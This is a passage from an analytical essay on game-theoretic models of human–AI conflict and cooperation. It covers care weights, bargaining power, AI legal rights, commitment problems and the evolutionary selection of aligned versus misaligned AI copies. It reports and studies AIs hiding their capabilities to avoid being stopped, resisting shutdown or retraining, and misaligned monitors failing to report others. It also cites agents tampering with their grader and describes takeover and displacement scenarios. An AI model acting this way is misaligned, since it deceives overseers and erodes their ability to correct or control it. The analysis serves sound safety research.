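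Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI. If conflict would destroy a fraction L of the AI's full output, the limit on the human share rises to 1 − θ + L. But for a fixed amount of damage, L shrinks as the AI's output grows. Damage of 5 units is half the output of an AI with c = 10 but a twentieth at c = 100. At θ = 1, the threat of that damage could secure the one-tenth share that humans need from the weaker AI but not from the stronger one.

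### The care weight that makes up for lost leverage

Now suppose that the AI is fully independent (θ = 1) and that humans can't impose any cost on it. Only care can then restore their old payoff. A lower bound on w follows in four steps:

1. If the AI gives humans a share x, it loses cx of goal output, which it weights by 1 − w. It gains the human payoff u_H(x), which it weights by w.
2. It therefore prefers sharing to keeping everything only if w·u_H(x) > (1 − w)·cx.
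3. Humans are better off than before only if x is above x_h. Because extra resources help them less and less, their payoff per unit of resources, u_H(x)/x, is then at most b_H/x_h.
4. So w·b_H must exceed (1 − w)·c·x_h, which means

w > c·x_h / (c·x_h + b_H).

This bound holds however the two sides bargain, but the exact requirement is higher if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. In that case, the AI stops giving humans resources once it values keeping the next unit more than giving it away, so w must be at least c/(c + m), where m is the value to humans of an extra unit at x_h. With s = 10, m is about 3.68.

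| Capability c | Lowest w under any bargaining | Lowest w if the AI has nearly all the power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

At c = 100, the AI shares nothing even with a care weight of 0.9. The first unit of resources would be worth 10 to humans, or 9 after weighting, while keeping it would be worth 10 to the AI after weighting.

The numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so a value such as w = 0.94 would mean little by itself for a real AI. Mohseni relies only on the trend, which is that the required w approaches 1 in any fixed units as the AI becomes more capable. The requirement also applies only if the AI cares about people's actual welfare. If it cares about a proxy that reflects their welfare with fidelity ψ, its effective care weight is only wψ/(1 − w + wψ). With w = 0.95 and ψ = 0.5, that is 0.90, which is below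 the requirement at c = 100.

### Does the AI's goal have a limit?

The requirement approaches 1 only under what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as capability rises, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to humans at x_h. Instrumental convergence supports part of this premise, but Mohseni assumes the other part, that the value of extra resources keeps rising with capability.

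Much less care for humans is enough if the AI can nearly finish its goal. Suppose its goal output is 1 − e^(−cy), where y is its share of the resources. At c = 10, an AI with 90% of the resources achieves 99.99% of what it could with all of them. The last tenth is almost worthless to it, though it would still keep that tenth if its care weight were exactly zero. A care weight of about 0.0003 is enough to restore humans' old payoff even if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, compared with 0.73 for the open-ended goal.

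Mohseni also solved the model at 16,384 combinations of parameters, once with goal output that grows with capability and once with output that doesn't. The required care weight was 0.9 or more at about 42% of the combinations in the first case and at none in the second. These percentages depend on the chosen parameter ranges, so they aren't probabilities, but they show how much the need for near-perfect alignment depends on the premise that goal output grows with capability.

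Growth could also make the premise false. If AI makes human resources more productive as fast as its own capability c grows, x_h shrinks at the same rate and c·x_h stays constant. With s equal to c, the two requirements then stay at 0.61 and 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni accepts this but argues that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far. That seems right for biological humans, and it means the long-run requirement depends on whether the AI can keep finding uses for the same land and energy.

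Even when goals are satiable, an AI needs to care about what people want if people also value control. Suppose humans give equal weight to consumption and to being able to correct the AI, and that no gain in consumption would make up for losing all control. Correction interferes with the AI's goal, so an AI with nearly all the bargaining power accepts it only if it cares enough about what people want. For an AI that would otherwise achieve its goal completely, w must be at least 0.5 if full control leads to a correction half the time, and at least 0.67 if it always does. The required w rises as oversight becomes more effective, but not as the AI becomes more capable.

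### Would a powerful AI leave people alone?

An AI that doesn't need humans may also have little reason to harm them. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people lose influence, eliminating them will become easier for AIs but less important. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to work against them. They would have more enemies if they ran the world's major governments.

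Barnett considers the objection that AIs might treat people the way humans treat wild animals, killing them by clearing forests without meaning them any harm. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment. People can negotiate, trade and make agreements. AIs may develop norms against harming less capable agents, because any of them could one day be less capable than others. People may also enhance their own abilities, for instance by uploading their minds to computers.

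In a comment on Barnett's post, Steven Byrnes argues that bargaining would do little to protect humans, because AIs that don't care about them could demand concessions in exchange for not attacking. As war became less risky for the AIs and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until the AIs offered only a painless death. Barnett replies that such extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth that humans could still have a comfortable retirement. He admits he hasn't fully defended this view.

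Their disagreement is largely about δ. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, δ = 0 and humans keep their old payoff even without an agreement. Mohseni accepts this case. But δ can be positive even if the AI isn't hostile, because competition for resources can also make people poorer. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger against deliberate extermination than against displacement. In the United States, most of the horse and mule population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although nobody saw horses as a threat. Unlike humans, horses couldn't own property or make agreements, so whether the comparison applies to people depends largely on whether AIs would still have to respect people's rights.

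### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Suppose humans have a good agreement with an AI today and can still stop it from becoming more capable and independent. If they don't stop it, both sides could gain, but the AI will be able to demand new terms later. It may promise not to, but nothing will enforce that promise once it is stronger. Humans may therefore stop it, even though both sides would prefer to let it grow stronger under binding terms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain some wars between declining and rising states.

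In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. At first, an AI with a care weight of at least 0.8 leaves humans all the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.95. After the rise, 30% of the resources would give them the same payoff, because human productivity has also risen. The AI could keep the other 70% and produce far more than before. But an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will leave humans that 30% only if its care weight is at least 0.995.

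| Care weight w | Later conditions in which humans wastefully stop the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

The percentages are shares of a grid of possible values for the AI's later independence and bargaining power. Stopping is more common at w = 0.8 than at w = 0 because a fairly caring AI gives humans a better deal today, so humans have more to lose. A binding commitment would prevent the waste at any care weight. Mohseni recommends making one while humans can still stop the AI, because the terms of a later commitment would reflect the AI's greater power.

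### Why behaviour may reveal little

Humans also have to know when to stop an AI. Suppose that 90% of highly capable AIs are aligned and worth 1 each to humans, while the other 10% are misaligned and worth −20 each. A highly capable AI is then worth −1.1 on average, so humans will stop any AI they know to be highly capable. Both kinds of AI gain by hiding their ability, because the misaligned one wants to pursue its own goal, and the aligned one also values continuing to run and expects to benefit people.

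If AIs lose little enough by hiding their ability and evaluators often miss it, every highly capable AI, aligned or misaligned, hides its ability in equilibrium, as long as such AIs are not too common. An evaluator who catches one hiding learns that it is capable but nothing about its alignment, and should still put the chance that it is misaligned at 10%. This result assumes that aligned and misaligned AIs are equally able to hide and that neither values honesty for its own sake. An aligned AI that did might reveal its ability, and hiding would then be evidence of misalignment. Mohseni advises against deciding whether to stop an AI based on capability alone, since that gives even an aligned AI a reason to fail its tests.

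### Trade under legal rights

Legal rights for AIs might make peace pay even if alignment is imperfect. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner can shut down or retrain a misaligned AI, and the AI has reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein give the resulting conflict these payoffs, with the human's first:

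| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans stay peaceful | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma at a different scale, so both sides attack. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because whoever won a war would leave no court able to enforce it. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much either, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little left to lose.

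Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. Each trade would be small, but many years of trade could be worth more than a victory. Suppose trade gives each side an extra 150 a year, and each year counts 5% less than the one before. The trade is then worth 150/0.05, or 3,000, in total, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000. Attacking a peaceful opponent still gives 5,000, so neither side gains by breaking the peace.

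Mutual attack remains an equilibrium in this illustration, because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets 0 instead of 1,000. Each side needs to be confident that the other will choose peace, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can provide a focal point for these expectations. Rights would also give AIs property and contracts to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them.

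The proposal depends on continued gains from trade. If those gains are 50 a year instead of 150, peace is worth only 4,000 and attack becomes more attractive. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people, but expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than many assume. Even an AI that is better than humans at every task has limited time, so it may gain by leaving less valuable work to them (the principle of comparative advantage). Mohseni replies that this work must be valuable enough to pay for what people need. If human help raises the AI's output by only 2% of its full level, the AI will give up at most 2% of the resources, less than the 10% needed to restore humans' old payoff.

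Falling gains from trade could lead to conflict even before they run out. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade helps the two sides avoid a preventive war, in which the stronger side attacks before its rival overtakes it. But if humans expect the AI to stop needing them by a certain date, they have reason to attack before then. Trade therefore seems most useful for keeping the peace while people build a more lasting basis for it.

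Barnett also supports legal freedoms in the main argument of his post, because he thinks an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a strong reason to hide them. An AI that wants paperclips and can own property may do better by buying them openly. Byrnes objects that a competent AI will look for profitable ways to break the law, wherever its limits are set. He adds that human law works partly because most police officers and judges care about following norms, and AIs may not. If AIs enforce the law after humans have lost their leverage, people's safety again depends on how well those AIs are aligned.

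### Which AIs spread?

Developers and users constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems, so aligned variants also have to compete with misaligned ones. Suppose an aligned variant leaves 10% of its resources to humans, a misaligned one leaves nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. In Mohseni's model, misaligned variants spread unless sanctions, such as fines or lost customers, take more than 10% of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of what they hold, the expected loss is 20% and those variants die out. If monitors catch only a fifth, the expected loss is 8% and the misaligned variants displace the aligned ones.

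Using AIs as monitors adds a tipping point. If misaligned monitors never report anyone, detection falls as misaligned variants spread. With a 50% detection rate at the start, sanctions stop working once half of the population is misaligned. One well-aligned AI can't make up for the others, because it grows more slowly the more it gives to humans, while an AI that gives less gains an increasing share of the resources.

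In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) find that selection can also favour an AI that helps humans, even when the AI gives something up to do so. Copies of an AI share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. If humans prefer to restore the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance against such a fault.

Suppose a shared failure occurs with probability q in each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), and helping costs a copy a fraction k of its normal growth. If humans restore only helpful copies and the AI can't restore itself, a family in which a share f of the copies help has a long-run growth rate of

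q·log(f) + (1 − q)·log(1 − kf) + a constant.

The logarithms appear because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A family that never helps grows fastest in normal times but disappears at the first failure. The growth rate is highest at f = q/k, or at f = 1 if q/k is larger than 1.

Two things reduce this share. Humans may restore the wrong copies, or the AI may be able to restore itself. Let a be the probability that humans restore a helpful copy and 1 − a the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. Let h be the AI's capacity for restoring itself, divided by the humans' capacity. For a above one half, the share becomes

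f = q/k − (1 − q)·(1 − a + h)/(2a − 1),

or 0 if this is negative. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

| Human accuracy a | AI's relative capacity h | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Selection therefore favours helpful behaviour only while the AI needs people and people can tell which copies helped them. Both conditions may weaken over time. An AI family can put resources into restoring itself, and once this protects it better than spending the same resources on helping humans, selection switches abruptly to favouring self-reliance. A growing AI population may also spread limited human support too thinly. Humans may stop checking which copies are helpful if checking takes a lot of effort and everyone shares the benefits.

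Some helpful behaviour may persist, but not enough for humans to survive. Suppose a helpful copy benefits human population growth as much as an unhelpful one harms it, and that AI's influence grows without limit as AIs become more numerous. More than half of the copies must then be helpful to prevent an eventual human decline, but selection supports at most 20% in the table. Lo and Zhao prove that humans die out in such a case if the AI population can outgrow them without their support. If the AI population can't recover from failures on its own, a human decline also weakens the AI, which keeps the human population from shrinking to zero.

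The timing of failures can also matter. In one set of 1,000 simulations, a larger human population could provide more support, which made helping more worthwhile. All the runs began in the same state and differed only in when failures happened. Humans reached lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of them.

Humans could instead restrict the copying of AIs they judge unhelpful. Lo and Zhao find that a moderate penalty can favour AIs that really comply, but a very strong one may favour AIs that fake compliance or evade the evaluation. They cite a 2026 capability test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. If humans later lose control over copying, selection can also undo the alignment the restrictions produced.

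Lo and Zhao are more optimistic than Mohseni about dependent AIs, because they identify a way to make helpfulness benefit an AI without any fines. But their insurance, like Mohseni's sanctions, depends on accurate judgement of what AIs do and power over what happens to them afterwards. AIs are harder to judge if they hide their abilities or behaviour, and harder to control as they become more independent. Neither model uses parameters estimated from real AI populations, so we can't use them to predict how soon this protection might fail.
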